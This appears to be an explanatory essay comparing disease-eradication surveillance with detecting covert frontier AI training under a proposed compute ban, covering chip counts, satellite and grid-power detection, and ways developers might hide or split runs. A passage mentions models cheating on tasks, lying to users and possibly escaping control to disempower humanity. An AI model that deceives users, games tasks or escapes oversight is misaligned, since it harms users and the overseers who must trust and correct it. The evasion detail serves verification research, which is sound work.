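# What disease eradication campaigns teach about detecting every unsanctioned frontier AI project

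## What eradication means, and what an AI ban would have to detect

Disease eradication is the deliberate and permanent reduction of an infection to zero worldwide. Governments and health agencies have achieved it twice, for smallpox in people and for rinderpest, a viral disease of cattle. Their campaigns against polio and Guinea worm, a parasite that people catch mostly from drinking water, began in the 1980s and have cut cases of both by more than 99 per cent, but neither disease has been eradicated. All four campaigns faced a problem of detection as well as a medical one. Once cases became rare, health workers had to find those that remained and, when they found none, judge whether they had missed any.

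Some AI researchers now propose a worldwide ban on training the most powerful AI systems because they fear that such systems could escape human control. A company or state could break the ban in secret, so monitors would face a problem similar to finding the last cases of a disease. The comparison is imperfect because violators, unlike a virus, could study the monitors' methods. But eradication campaigns produced precise concepts and decades of data on how well organised searches work when almost no cases remain, while the debate about verifying an AI ban is only a few years old.

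### Control, elimination, eradication

The usual definitions of disease control, elimination, eradication and extinction go back to the Dahlem Workshop, a scientific meeting held in March 1997. Dowdle's *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* sets them out. Control means reducing a disease to a locally acceptable level and keeping it there with continuing effort, as health services do with diarrhoeal diseases. Elimination means reaching zero in a defined area, again with measures that must continue. The workshop distinguished eliminating a disease from eliminating the infection that causes it, since a country can be rid of neonatal tetanus while the bacterium stays in its soil. Eradication is the permanent reduction to zero of the worldwide incidence of infection, after which, in Dowdle's words, "intervention measures are no longer needed". Extinction, of which Dowdle had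 no example, goes further and means that the agent no longer survives anywhere, even in a laboratory.

A disease is eradicated only when nobody is infected, even without symptoms. This is much harder to confirm than an absence of patients, because most people who catch poliovirus are never paralysed and the virus can spread among them unseen. Eradication also requires that the effort can end. A country that has reached zero infections but must keep vaccinating against imported ones has eliminated the disease but not eradicated it. By the same standard, an AI ban that always needed inspectors would be a form of elimination, even if nobody anywhere were breaking it.

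Specialists have argued over these terms. At a 1998 conference in Atlanta, a year after Dahlem, one group wanted to replace "elimination" with "regional eradication". Under the group's wording, which the CDC (the US public health agency) published, a region could stop its control measures once there was no longer a risk of importing the disease. The Dahlem terms are still the ones commonly used.

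"Endgame" is a looser word for the last phase of a campaign, when cases are few and finding them has become the main task. The Carter Center, which leads the Guinea worm campaign, describes an example in its newsletter, *Guinea Worm Wrap-Up #331* (2026). In January 2026, health workers in the Gambella region of Ethiopia identified a 29-year-old man with a worm about to emerge from his body. A response team then visited 3,286 households, interviewed 13,056 people, and checked 881 dogs and 282 cats. They found no further infection, but could not say whether another person or animal had picked up the parasite from the same pond as the man.

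### Two diseases gone, two unfinished

The World Health Assembly declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. The UN's food agency and the World Organisation for Animal Health did the same for rinderpest in 2011.

More wild polio cases have been reported so far in 2026 than in all of 2025. Laboratories confirmed 52 cases in 2025, 31 in Pakistan and 21 in Afghanistan (Herriman, *Polio cases rise in Afghanistan*, 2026). These are the only two countries where the wild virus still circulates continuously. The world total for 2026 was 22 by late August, then rose quickly. Afghanistan alone had reached 42 by 23 October (Xinhua, *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases*, 2026), and a day later *World Polio Day 2026* (The Sentinel, 2026) gave a global figure of 48. On 4 December Pakistan announced its twelfth case, a five-year-old in Bannu district, where insecurity has kept vaccinators away from some children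 (Xinhua, *Pakistan reports 12th polio case of 2026*, 2026). The two latest national counts add up to 54 cases, which is a minimum because the Afghan count is six weeks old.

Guinea worm looks closer to eradication if you count only human cases. In 1986 an estimated 3.5 million people fell ill. According to the Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Disease Reaches All-Time Low* (2026), there were 15 human cases in 2024 and 10 in 2025: four in Chad, four in Ethiopia and two in South Sudan. The World Health Organization (WHO) repeated the figure of 10 in a November 2026 press release, carried by allAfrica (2026). The Ethiopian man was the only confirmed human case in 2026 up to the end of April. In July health authorities in Macina, Mali, confirmed another, according to Studio Tamani's *Macina : un cas humain de ver de Guinée enregistré, la sensibilisation renforcée* (2026), so the year's count is at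 least two.

The same worm also infects dogs, cats and baboons, and the number of infections found in animals has hardly changed. The CDC report *Progress Toward Eradication of Dracunculiasis (Guinea Worm Disease)* gives 664 animal infections for 2024, and the provisional national figures for 2025 add up to about 680. The number of places with any infection, human or animal, fell from 251 in 2024 to 159 in 2025, the Carter Center (2026) reports, and Cameroon, the worst-affected country in 2025, cut its animal infections by 65 per cent in the first four months of 2026. In November, however, Alwihda Info's *Tchad : ver de Guinée au Moyen-Chari* (2026) described a new rise among animals in southern Chad. All these figures count only the infections people found, and the Carter Center says genetic comparison of the worms confirms that every country with continuing transmission misses some.

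### Why training a powerful AI leaves traces

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. Researchers measure the size of a training run by counting the arithmetic operations this takes, called FLOP (short for floating-point operations). They commonly estimate the total as six times the number of adjustable numbers in the model times the number of word fragments in the training data. Training a model with 70 billion adjustable numbers on 2.4 trillion word fragments therefore takes about 10^24 FLOP.

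The H100, a data-centre chip made by the American company Nvidia, performs at most about 990 trillion of these operations a second. It cost around $30,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) estimates that it is three to ten times as powerful as most consumer PC hardware. Since many kinds of AI chip exist, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents so that they can count mixed hardware in a single unit. The largest training runs of 2025 took something like 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so it is reasonable to assume that they work at half their peak speed. At that rate, one H100 would need about 32,000 years to complete such a run. Developers therefore run tens or hundreds of thousands of chips in parallel for months.

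That concentration makes detection plausible. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists the physical signs. Each chip draws roughly as much power as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much as a small city. The site needs heavy transmission lines and continuous cooling, which gives the building a distinctive heat signature, and satellites can pick out such sites. Chips hidden inside a mountain would still need power, and even 10,000 of them running on diesel generators would burn about a tank truck of fuel a day.

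Only a few firms, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, can manufacture the chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds one of the key machines. People who know how to improve training methods are also scarce. By the website's estimate, they number in the hundreds or low thousands, though the true number could be much higher. The website concludes that states could probably find every relevant data centre as long as a leading model takes more than 100,000 chips to train. But the strictest proposal for a ban would prohibit far smaller training runs, to which that conclusion may not apply.

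### The MIRI draft agreement

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, or a size of chip cluster, above which rules apply. The most detailed strict scheme built on such thresholds comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would aim to prevent artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to build it safely. Scher and colleagues think that could take decades.

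The draft would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The limit for post-training, the further training of an existing model, would be 10^23 FLOP. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would locate existing chips using supply-chain records, power consumption, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Inspectors would then have continuing physical access to the chips.

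Some arithmetic shows what these limits would ask of the monitors. The table assumes H100s running at half their peak speed.

| Training run | Total FLOP | H100s needed to finish in 90 days | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring begins | 10^22 | 3 | 15 days |
| Prohibition begins | 10^24 | 260 | 4 years |
| DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of January 2025 | about 4 × 10^24 | about 1,000 | 16 years |
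| Largest runs of 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | 130,000 | 2,000 years |

The smallest illegal run would thus take about 260 chips for three months. The chips would cost about $8 million and use as much electricity as a few hundred homes. Satellite images and transmission lines are good evidence of projects in the bottom row of the table but poor evidence of those in the second. Detection is even harder at the lower threshold. An owner of 16 unregistered chips, which is a legal number, could pass 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks, and a register of large clusters would not show it.

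MIRI's original text covered chips in one place, chips joined by connections faster than 25 gigabits a second, and chips "networked to perform workloads together". This prohibited spreading a run over thousands of small sites linked by ordinary internet connections, but an inspector who found one site would see a cluster of legal size, and its owner could deny that it was part of a larger run. To make such evasion harder, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds a memory limit, so that a cluster also counts if its chips hold more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount on 16 H100s. Chips with a lot of memory for their speed reach the memory limit before the original one, so each hidden site can hold fewer of them. MIRI calculates that the change nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and forces the evader to use five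 times as many sites, tens of thousands in all. The calculation relies on a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to scales nobody has tried.

Some critics find the 16-chip threshold needlessly strict, because a cluster of that size would need two millennia to repeat one of the largest runs of 2025, and those runs caused no catastrophe. By contrast, a commenter on MIRI's explanation of its thresholds thinks superintelligence might be possible with 10^20 FLOP, about 27 hours on one H100. No inspectorate could police training that small, so the commenter advises designing a plan that does not depend on policing it. Scher and colleagues choose a low figure because, as they admit, nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous.

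They also expect dangerous capabilities to require less computation over time. Better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given capability by about a factor of three each year. At that pace, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, which three H100s could perform in three months. The draft therefore restricts research into better algorithms as well as the use of chips. The research restriction is its most intrusive provision, but the chip limits would become less effective over time without it.

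MIRI argues that a coalition that controls advanced chips, chip factories and cloud services could still deter and detect AI projects run by countries that refuse to join.

No such treaty is in force. Scher and colleagues say that the political will does not exist, and Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) repeat this in the July 2026 conference version. Tens of thousands of people signed a call in late 2025 to prohibit superintelligence, but the proposals under discussion in December 2026 were narrower. Members of the US Congress had proposed three schemes that would let the US government block dangerous models (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026), but none was law. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI had suggested that laboratories agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people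 AI can get* (2026).

### Three readings of "near zero"

People who want covert AI development "close to zero" may mean different things. One possible meaning is that nobody attempts it, which corresponds to zero infections in disease eradication. This is the hardest version to confirm, because an unnoticed attempt doesn't change the official count. Achieving it depends at least as much on what governments and companies want as on surveillance.

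On a more modest reading, attempts may happen, but monitors must notice every one above a stated size. This standard means little until the size is specified, because a regime that would notice every project of 100,000 chips might miss most projects of 260 chips.

The third reading is that no undetected project succeeds in building the superintelligence that the ban exists to prevent. A project may then stay hidden for a year and do no lasting harm, if someone finds and stops it before it succeeds. Guinea worm programmes similarly call a case "contained" when they have found the patient in time and kept the emerging worm out of any water source, so that the infection doesn't spread. In 2025 they contained four of the ten human cases.

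The same surveillance can fail badly on the second reading and do tolerably on the third. Suppose that over some period N groups start covert projects, that monitors notice each one in time with probability p, and that an unnoticed project succeeds with probability s. If the projects are independent, the chance that at least one goes unnoticed is 1 − p^N, and the chance that at least one succeeds undetected is 1 − [1 − (1 − p)s]^N. With ten projects, p = 0.9 and s = 0.1, numbers chosen only for illustration, the regime has a 65 per cent chance of missing at least one project and a chance of just under 10 per cent of missing at least one that succeeds.

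Whether 10 per cent is tolerable depends on what one success would do. A missed case of smallpox could start an outbreak, but health workers could find it and vaccinate the people around it. Supporters of a ban think superintelligence would allow no such recovery. They argue that training produces behaviour that nobody wrote and nobody can fully read in the model's numbers, so nobody can reliably give the system a chosen goal. Today's models already cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts to stop them. A system with unintended goals and abilities far above human ones could permanently disempower humanity. Scher and colleagues write that prevention has to be global "because any actor building ASI, anywhere on earth, would threaten everyone."

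Many experts do not accept this, or accept it only as a possibility. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task, so most put the risk below 10 per cent. Some researchers expect early advanced systems to help work out how to control later ones. Others would rely on stronger defences against a rogue system. Scher and colleagues reply that the first plan is a gamble, since the early systems may themselves be untrustworthy, and that defences may arrive after the attack. Neither side has a decisive test, because nobody has built a superintelligence.

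We can include this disagreement in the calculation as q, the probability that an undetected success ends in catastrophe. If q is 0.1, the ten imaginary projects carry a combined risk of about 1 per cent. If q is close to 1, as the strongest supporters of a ban believe, the risk is nearly 10 per cent. Scher and colleagues regard even a 10 per cent chance of extinction as unacceptable, so with q that high, a regime that detects nine projects in ten is not good enough. Someone who thinks q is near zero has little reason to go beyond control.

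## Surveillance sensitivity: the chance that a case is noticed

The example of ten covert projects assumed that monitors would notice each one with probability 0.9. Epidemiologists call this kind of probability sensitivity, and they use the word for two quantities that can differ greatly. Case sensitivity is the probability that someone notices one existing case. System sensitivity is the probability that surveillance produces at least one alarm in a stated period if the disease is present. A figure for system sensitivity means little without stating how much disease is present, since a thousand infections are easier to find than one. *Monitoring of chronic wasting disease (CWD) (IV)*, a study of a fatal disease of deer, therefore defines system sensitivity relative to a minimum level of infection.

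If k cases exist, and someone notices each with probability p independently of the others, the chance of missing them all is (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one alarm is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.1, a single case has a 10 per cent chance of raising the alarm, ten cases have a 65 per cent chance and thirty have a 96 per cent chance. But Cameron, Meyer and colleagues point out in *Quantification of the sensitivity of early detection surveillance* (2020) that an alarm which depends on many cases may come too late for a quick and cheap response.

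To notice every covert AI project, monitors need high case sensitivity, with each project counted as a case. But if one project runs on a hundred small sites, each site is also a case, and monitors need to find only one to learn that something is going on.

Cameron and colleagues break case sensitivity down further, into the product of three probabilities. To catch the first infected farm in time, vets must have it under surveillance, examine it within the time allowed and reach the right diagnosis. Suppose a scheme covers 80 per cent of farms, vets visit every four weeks but have only one week to catch the disease, and their examination detects 95 per cent of infected herds. Case sensitivity is then 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.95, or 19 per cent. A perfect diagnostic test would raise it only to 20 per cent.

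### Six hundred infections for one paralysed child

Smallpox gave its victims a distinctive rash, but poliovirus paralyses only about one infected person in 200. Even if doctors reported every case of paralysis, the case sensitivity for infections would be only 0.5 per cent. The chance that at least one of k infected people is paralysed is 1 − 0.995^k, which reaches 50 per cent at about 138 infections, 95 per cent at about 598 and 99 per cent at about 920.

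Real surveillance does worse, because several more steps have to follow paralysis before a case is detected. Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues (2026) list these steps for Nigeria in *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*. They assume that the family seeks care and the clinic notifies the case about 90 per cent of the time, though the figure could be as low as 60. Staff then have to collect two good stool samples within 14 days, and the laboratory has to find the virus, which it does in about 97 per cent of infected samples. If staff obtain good samples from 95 per cent of patients, the 600 infections rise to about 720, or to about 1,080 with notification at 60 per cent.

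These figures hold only if the chances are independent, and often they are not. Polio persists in places vaccinators cannot reach, where clinics may also be shut. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the infected district is wholly outside surveillance, system sensitivity cannot exceed 90 per cent, however many infections occur there.

### The Indian smallpox searches

Smallpox was easy to see, but the authorities did not always hear about it. Until late 1971, Indian officials treated a missing report as a report of no cases, which could hide outbreaks. *Smallpox and Its Eradication* (1988), the history of the campaign by Fenner and colleagues, describes how health workers in early 1972 traced an outbreak in Hyderabad to Gulbarga, a district of 1.7 million people in a neighbouring state. Gulbarga had a medical college, a large hospital and 71 health centres and dispensaries. Investigators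 found 730 unreported cases there, in 81 outbreaks going back almost 15 months. Some health-centre staff lived in villages with major outbreaks and had not reported them.

India had by then begun to require a weekly report from every health centre, including an explicit "nil" if it had seen no cases. An official could no longer hide an outbreak just by sending nothing. The reform did not help find patients who never came to a health centre, and in the autumn of 1973 the government and WHO started to look for them.

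*India and the Himalayan Area*, the book's chapter on these searches, describes how a search worker visited one village or section of a town each day, carrying a picture of a smallpox patient. He asked village leaders, watchmen, teachers, schoolchildren and people in tea-shops whether they had seen anyone like that in the past two months, then called at two or three houses in each of four parts of the village. A round took seven to ten days. These early searches did not cover every house, but D. A. Henderson, who led WHO's campaign, says in the interview *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* that the 130,000 health workers who took part eventually visited them all.

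In the October 1973 search, searchers asked about a two-month period and found 5,989 cases in Uttar Pradesh and 3,826 in Bihar. The two states had reported 1,398 and 1,144 cases for August and September, which suggests that routine reporting had caught between a fifth and a third of cases. The true share was probably lower, since a later check showed that the searchers had missed many villages and some entire areas.

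The first search in West Bengal, by contrast, found only 75 cases. Floods kept the workers out of seven of the state's 16 districts, and the organisers could not tell whether the other nine had little smallpox or had been searched poorly. A more extensive search in October found infection in just 143 of some 38,000 villages, which supported the view that there was little smallpox.

To avoid such doubts, supervisors checked the searchers' work. After each round a state team was supposed to visit 100 villages, 10 markets and 30 schools. The teams chose the least accessible villages, reasoning that workers who had done well there had probably done well elsewhere. In 1974 the programme also set a standard of detecting at least 75 per cent of outbreaks within 14 days of the first patient falling ill.

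When India began searching for smallpox more thoroughly, its recorded cases rose to 88,114 in 1973, the highest total since 1958, and to 188,003 in 1974. Bihar had a real epidemic in 1974, but Fenner and colleagues attribute much of the apparent rise to more complete reporting, an explanation that foreign journalists doubted. Yet the last Indian case came little more than 18 months after the first search. The early figures from an AI inspectorate that was starting to work well might be similarly hard to interpret, since a jump in discovered violations could mean either more cheating or better detection.

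### Counting paralysis that is not polio

Polio programmes check whether a district reports cases of acute flaccid paralysis, a sudden limp weakness of the limbs, to tell a district without polio from one where nobody is looking for it. The condition has many causes besides poliovirus, including other viruses, bacteria and toxins, so some children develop it every year even where there is no polio. If a district reports no paralysed children, its doctors are probably failing to notice or report them, and would probably miss a polio case as well.

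The standard is at least two reported cases of non-polio paralysis a year per 100,000 children under 15, with good stool samples from at least 80 per cent of paralysed patients. Laboratories test the samples, so even a false alarm exercises every step of detection, from the parents to the virologist. Countries without polio keep counting too. Greece has been officially free of the disease since 2002, and *Surveillance of Acute Flaccid Paralysis (AFP) in Greece* treats the yearly number of paralysis reports as a measure of the country's ability to detect it. A falling count can also show that surveillance has weakened. In 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, testing of paralysis cases fell by 34 per cent worldwide and 46 per cent in Africa, according to *Ethiopia towards polio eradication*. Fewer polio reports that year would therefore have been weak evidence that the disease had declined.

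National averages can hide local gaps. *Progress toward poliomyelitis eradication* reports that 25 of 28 high-risk countries met both targets in 2024, but only 389 of the 499 regions in such countries did.

Nigeria is the best example of why it is risky to rely on the indicator. Between August 2014 and June 2016 the country found no wild poliovirus, and most of its districts were reporting paralysis at at least ten times the target rate. In July 2016 the virus turned up in Borno, a north-eastern state where conflict had cut off many communities. Its closest known relative was a virus last seen in the region in 2013, so it had probably been spreading unnoticed for years.

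Nightingale and colleagues estimate that the system in those years had only a 5 to 9 per cent chance each month of detecting infection at a level of one in 100,000 children in at least one district. If infection stayed at that level and each month was an independent chance to find it, the probability of at least one detection in 23 months was between 69 and 89 per cent. Nearly two years without a detection was therefore unlikely, but not very surprising. High paralysis counts showed that doctors in most of Nigeria were alert, but were not evidence about villages that doctors could not reach.

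### Virus in the sewage

Infected people shed poliovirus in their faeces whether or not they fall ill, so a laboratory can find it in waste water before anyone is paralysed. In the standard example, laboratories in Israel repeatedly found wild poliovirus in sewage in 2013, but doctors never identified a paralysed patient, so a programme that relied on paralysis alone would have missed the outbreak. Israel had vaccinated nearly all its children with inactivated vaccine, which protects against paralysis but does not stop the virus infecting the gut and spreading.

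Sewage sampling works very well where it exists. In Nigerian districts where the sampling sites covered more than a tenth of the population, Nightingale and colleagues estimated its average monthly sensitivity at 96 per cent. Across all districts the average was 2.6 per cent, because on average only 3 per cent of a district's population lived within five kilometres of an active site. Adding sites raised sensitivity, and by mid-2018 sewage sampling was contributing more to the overall sensitivity of Nigeria's surveillance system than paralysis reports did. But formal sewers, which are the easiest places to sample, tend to serve richer households with a lower risk of polio.

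Combining the methods makes detection more likely. If one misses an infection with probability 0.8 and another, independently, with probability 0.7, both miss it with probability 0.56. The gain is smaller when the same obstacle disrupts both. For example, a war that closes a clinic may also stop people from collecting sewage samples.

### What a computing site gives away

Power supply and cooling reveal the largest data centres, but at smaller sites these are less conspicuous, as are deliveries and staff. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines at what size each detection method would stop working if the owner made no effort to hide the site.

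| H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Typical cooling plant | What else looks like this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Few buildings of this size |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatt | Ordinary packaged air-conditioning units | A large share of commercial buildings |

The cooling plant is the most useful clue in satellite images. A 10,000-chip site fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. A 100-chip site fits inside a 12-metre container, and its air conditioners look like those on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings. The smallest training run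 that MIRI's draft would prohibit, 260 chips for three months, falls between the bottom two rows of the table.

Other traces are also fainter at small sites, which have fewer employees who might talk and attract less public notice. Power consumption narrows the search at 10 megawatts, where there are perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide, though smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady loads of that size. At 0.1 megawatts, a site is one among millions of mid-sized electricity customers. Chips exchange most of their training data inside the building, so intercepting outside traffic may reveal little. Vibration sensors can help confirm a suspicion about an underground site, but only if someone has installed them nearby.

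Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents are still mostly detectable and that detection gets much harder below that. They acknowledge that their evidence for this boundary is thin. It comes from a program that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program recognised every site above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four below, which drew 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. With only four such sites, a program that catches half of them on average would still miss all four about once in 16 tests. Intelligence agencies have better images and secret sources, so they may be able to find smaller sites than an open-source program can.

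Very large data centers that nobody is hiding are easy to study in detail. In *Google Omaha*, the research group Epoch AI uses satellite images, cooling equipment, regulatory filings and other evidence to estimate that a Google site in Nebraska has the computing power of 199,000 H100 chips and 237 megawatts of power for its computers. The group has used land-use maps and gas turbine permits to study other sites, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. A covert developer would avoid filing the permits and might disguise the cooling equipment.

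Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines hiding a data centre on the seabed. Once finished, it might be completely invisible to satellites, but satellites can watch the fabrication yards and cable-laying ships needed to build it, and repairs would bring ships back. A disused mine would be easier to maintain, and an ordinary-looking industrial building would be the easiest to set up, since chips can arrive in normal deliveries. Case sensitivity therefore changes over the life of a site, and monitors may have their best chance of noticing an underwater or underground centre during its construction.

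Timing also matters for sites that nobody disguises. A three-month training run could begin and end between two yearly satellite surveys. If runs start at random times, about a quarter of them will be under way when analysts survey the area, so even a perfect image-recognition program would catch at most about a quarter in progress. A later survey may still find the building, but the model may already have been trained.

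### Reading the electricity meter

Satellites are poor at finding sites of 16 chips, the largest that MIRI's draft would leave unregistered, but electricity companies might do better. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) calculates that 16 H100s with their servers and cooling draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households. That load would be conspicuous in a house but not in a business, since about 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kilowatts.

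The site's steady electricity use gives it away. Most businesses use far more electricity by day than by night, so their average load is only about half their peak. Chips that train around the clock keep the average close to the peak. Parshall looked at 796 real buildings averaging over 50 kilowatts and found just six whose average was typically above 90 per cent of the peak. A computing site with its own meter should therefore stand out. To hide this, an owner could run the chips only during business hours, but would then need about twice as many to do the same work.

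Parshall's result is much more hopeful than that of Koopmanschap and Barten, who see no distinguishing power signature even at 100 chips. They compared such a site with all the businesses that run refrigerators or telephone equipment day and night, while Parshall measured how rare a really flat load is. But Parshall used a convenience sample of mostly campus buildings, and it left out buildings between 25 and 50 kilowatts, where a 16-chip site would fall.

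Utilities already find loads of this size. Sacramento's municipal utility gave police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, about a seventh of what a 16-chip site would draw. In 2018 the utility in Chelan County, Washington, found cryptocurrency mines in homes by looking for sustained jumps in consumption. The closest precedent is in British Columbia, where cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates there were some 4,000 sites at the peak, each drawing 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility, BC Hydro, looked for theft by comparing the power entering parts of its network with the total on customers' meters. It eventually cut theft by more than 80 per cent.

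That reduction is not an estimate of case sensitivity, because some growers may have given up or started paying for their power. The method worked because the growers were stealing electricity. An AI developer who pays the bill leaves no gap between the two totals, so the utility has to recognise the site from its pattern of use.

A careful evader would put the chips behind the meter of a larger business. Parshall tested a crude way to find them, using past readings from 804 real meters at 14 locations. He added a constant load of about 26 kilowatts to each record to represent a hidden site, then flagged every meter whose monthly consumption rose by at least 20 per cent and stayed up for six months. He estimates that this test would miss 17 to 26 per cent of sites hidden in American businesses that use between one and five times as much power as the site. In some groups of businesses using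 three to five times as much, it missed 55 to 75 per cent. When the business uses more than five times as much, the extra load is too small to get the meter flagged by itself, and he assumes that inspectors would have to visit.

The same experiment shows that higher sensitivity brings more false alarms. With no hidden load added, the simple rule raised an alarm at 17 of the 804 meters. Parshall cut the false alarms to four by also requiring consumption to become steadier, but this stricter rule missed 46 to 69 per cent of the hidden sites that the simple rule had caught. He expects better methods to combine high sensitivity with few false alarms, for example by detecting the rhythmic dips in power that occur during training. In recordings from two campuses, he could often find that rhythm at a building's own supply, but the loads of other buildings easily masked it higher up the network.

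Even a perfect version of the six-month rule would come too late for a three-month run. None of this works without the electricity companies' cooperation, either. Parshall assumes that the readings are honest and does not consider sites that generate their own power. His methods suit a government searching its own country for private cheats, but they would be of little use against a government that was running the covert project itself and could falsify the readings.

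### One training run on many sites

A developer can spread a training run over many small sites that each train their own copy of the model and periodically exchange updates. Each site is then harder to notice, but monitors have more chances to find one. Parshall calculates how many 16-chip sites a run would need to finish within two years. The right-hand column of the table below applies the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k to those counts, and the last row extends his assumptions to the smallest run that MIRI's draft would prohibit.

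| Total FLOP | 16-chip sites needed | Case sensitivity per site for a 95 per cent chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 1,313 | 0.2 per cent |
| 10^26 | 131 | 2.3 per cent |
| 10^25 | 13 | 21 per cent |
| 10^24 | 2 | 78 per cent |

(He assumes a faster, less precise kind of arithmetic than the earlier table did, so each chip gets through more work.)

Monitors can miss nearly every site in one of the largest runs and still discover the project, just as a health service can miss hundreds of polio infections and still detect the outbreak from one paralysed child. This advantage almost disappears at 10^24 FLOP, because an evader who can wait two and a half years needs only one site, which makes system sensitivity equal to case sensitivity. A low compute threshold therefore makes each site harder to detect and leaves fewer sites to find.

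The right-hand column is optimistic because it treats the sites as independent. One developer would probably use the same disguise at all of them. If all 130 sites sit behind the meters of large factories that the utility never flags, the utility is no more likely to notice 130 sites than one. But 130 sites need electricians and repair staff, any of whom might talk.

### What could serve as AI's paralysis count?

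If an AI inspectorate reported no violations, outsiders would have the same doubt as the organisers of the first search in West Bengal. The inspectorate would need an equivalent of non-polio paralysis, meaning something harmless that resembles a violation, occurs at a roughly known rate and triggers the same investigation.

False alarms are the natural candidate for a similar test of AI inspections. Cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and university computer clusters can all look like covert AI sites from outside, so diligent inspectors should regularly come across them. Parshall's simple rule flagged about 2 per cent of ordinary meters. If that rate held in a region with 10,000 similar meters, inspectors there should have had around 200 false alarms to investigate over a comparable period. An office that reported only five would need to explain why. As with polio, the count would have to be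 local, because a national average could hide an idle office among diligent ones.

The weakness of this measure is that nobody knows the proper background rate. Childhood paralysis from causes other than polio is common and stable enough for WHO to set one minimum rate for many countries. But the number of cryptocurrency mines varies with the price of bitcoin, and the number of cold stores depends on what a region produces. Inspectors could also meet a quota by flagging buildings that are obviously supermarkets. Polio programmes guard against empty reporting by requiring stool samples, and an AI regime would similarly have to require evidence from each visit, such as photographs and an inventory of the machines.

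Planted test sites would measure case sensitivity directly. A separate team could set up imitation sites without telling the inspectors where they were, then count how many the inspectors found. To test electricity meter monitoring, the team could run 26 kilowatts of electric heaters day and night, which would produce the same steady load as the chips. To test satellite monitoring, it could leave some real data centres off the list of known sites and see whether the analysts found them.

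Many such tests would be necessary. If inspectors find all of ten planted sites, the true case sensitivity could still be as low as 74 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that sensitivity is at least 90 per cent, the figure in the example of ten covert projects, would take 29 successes in a row, and showing that it is at least 95 per cent would take 59. Each size of site would need its own series of tests, because finding sites with 10,000 chips is no evidence that inspectors can find sites with 16.

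The result would also apply only to the disguises the testers had thought of. Inspectors might find every heater in a rented warehouse and still overlook chips inside a steelworks with its own power station. The Indian supervisors dealt with a similar problem by checking the villages hardest to reach. Testers could likewise spend most of their effort on the sites they think inspectors are most likely to miss, and hire people with experience of evasion to design them.

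## Hidden reservoirs: what survives outside the watched population

Planted test sites give no information about places that nobody has thought to search. Such a place may hold a reservoir, which is epidemiologists' term for a population or stock outside surveillance that lets a disease persist or return.

If an eradication programme examines only people, more alert doctors would find a missed case, such as a child with unreported polio. But a reservoir of infected animals would stay hidden, however good the doctors were, until someone thought to examine animals.

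### Yellow fever in the forest

In 1915 the Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity, set out to eradicate yellow fever, a viral disease that often kills. The foundation assumed that the virus survived by passing from person to person through *Aedes aegypti*, a mosquito that breeds in household water jars and cisterns. People who recovered were immune for life, so the virus would need a steady supply of people who had never had it, and only large towns seemed to have enough births and newcomers to provide one. The foundation therefore expected that if health workers cleared the mosquito from those towns, the disease would die out in the villages by itself.

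For a while the theory seemed right. The campaign rid Guayaquil, Ecuador's main port, of yellow fever in 1919, and by the mid-1920s north-eastern Brazil was the only known focus left in the Americas. Then in 1928 an epidemic struck Rio de Janeiro, which had been free of the disease for about twenty years. Four years later Fred Soper, who ran the foundation's work in Brazil, and his colleagues investigated an outbreak in a rural valley in Espírito Santo and found no *Aedes aegypti* there. Researchers later established that the virus lived in forest monkeys and was spread among them by mosquitoes that bred in tree holes. People caught it when they went into the forest to cut timber or clear land, and could then carry it to a town.

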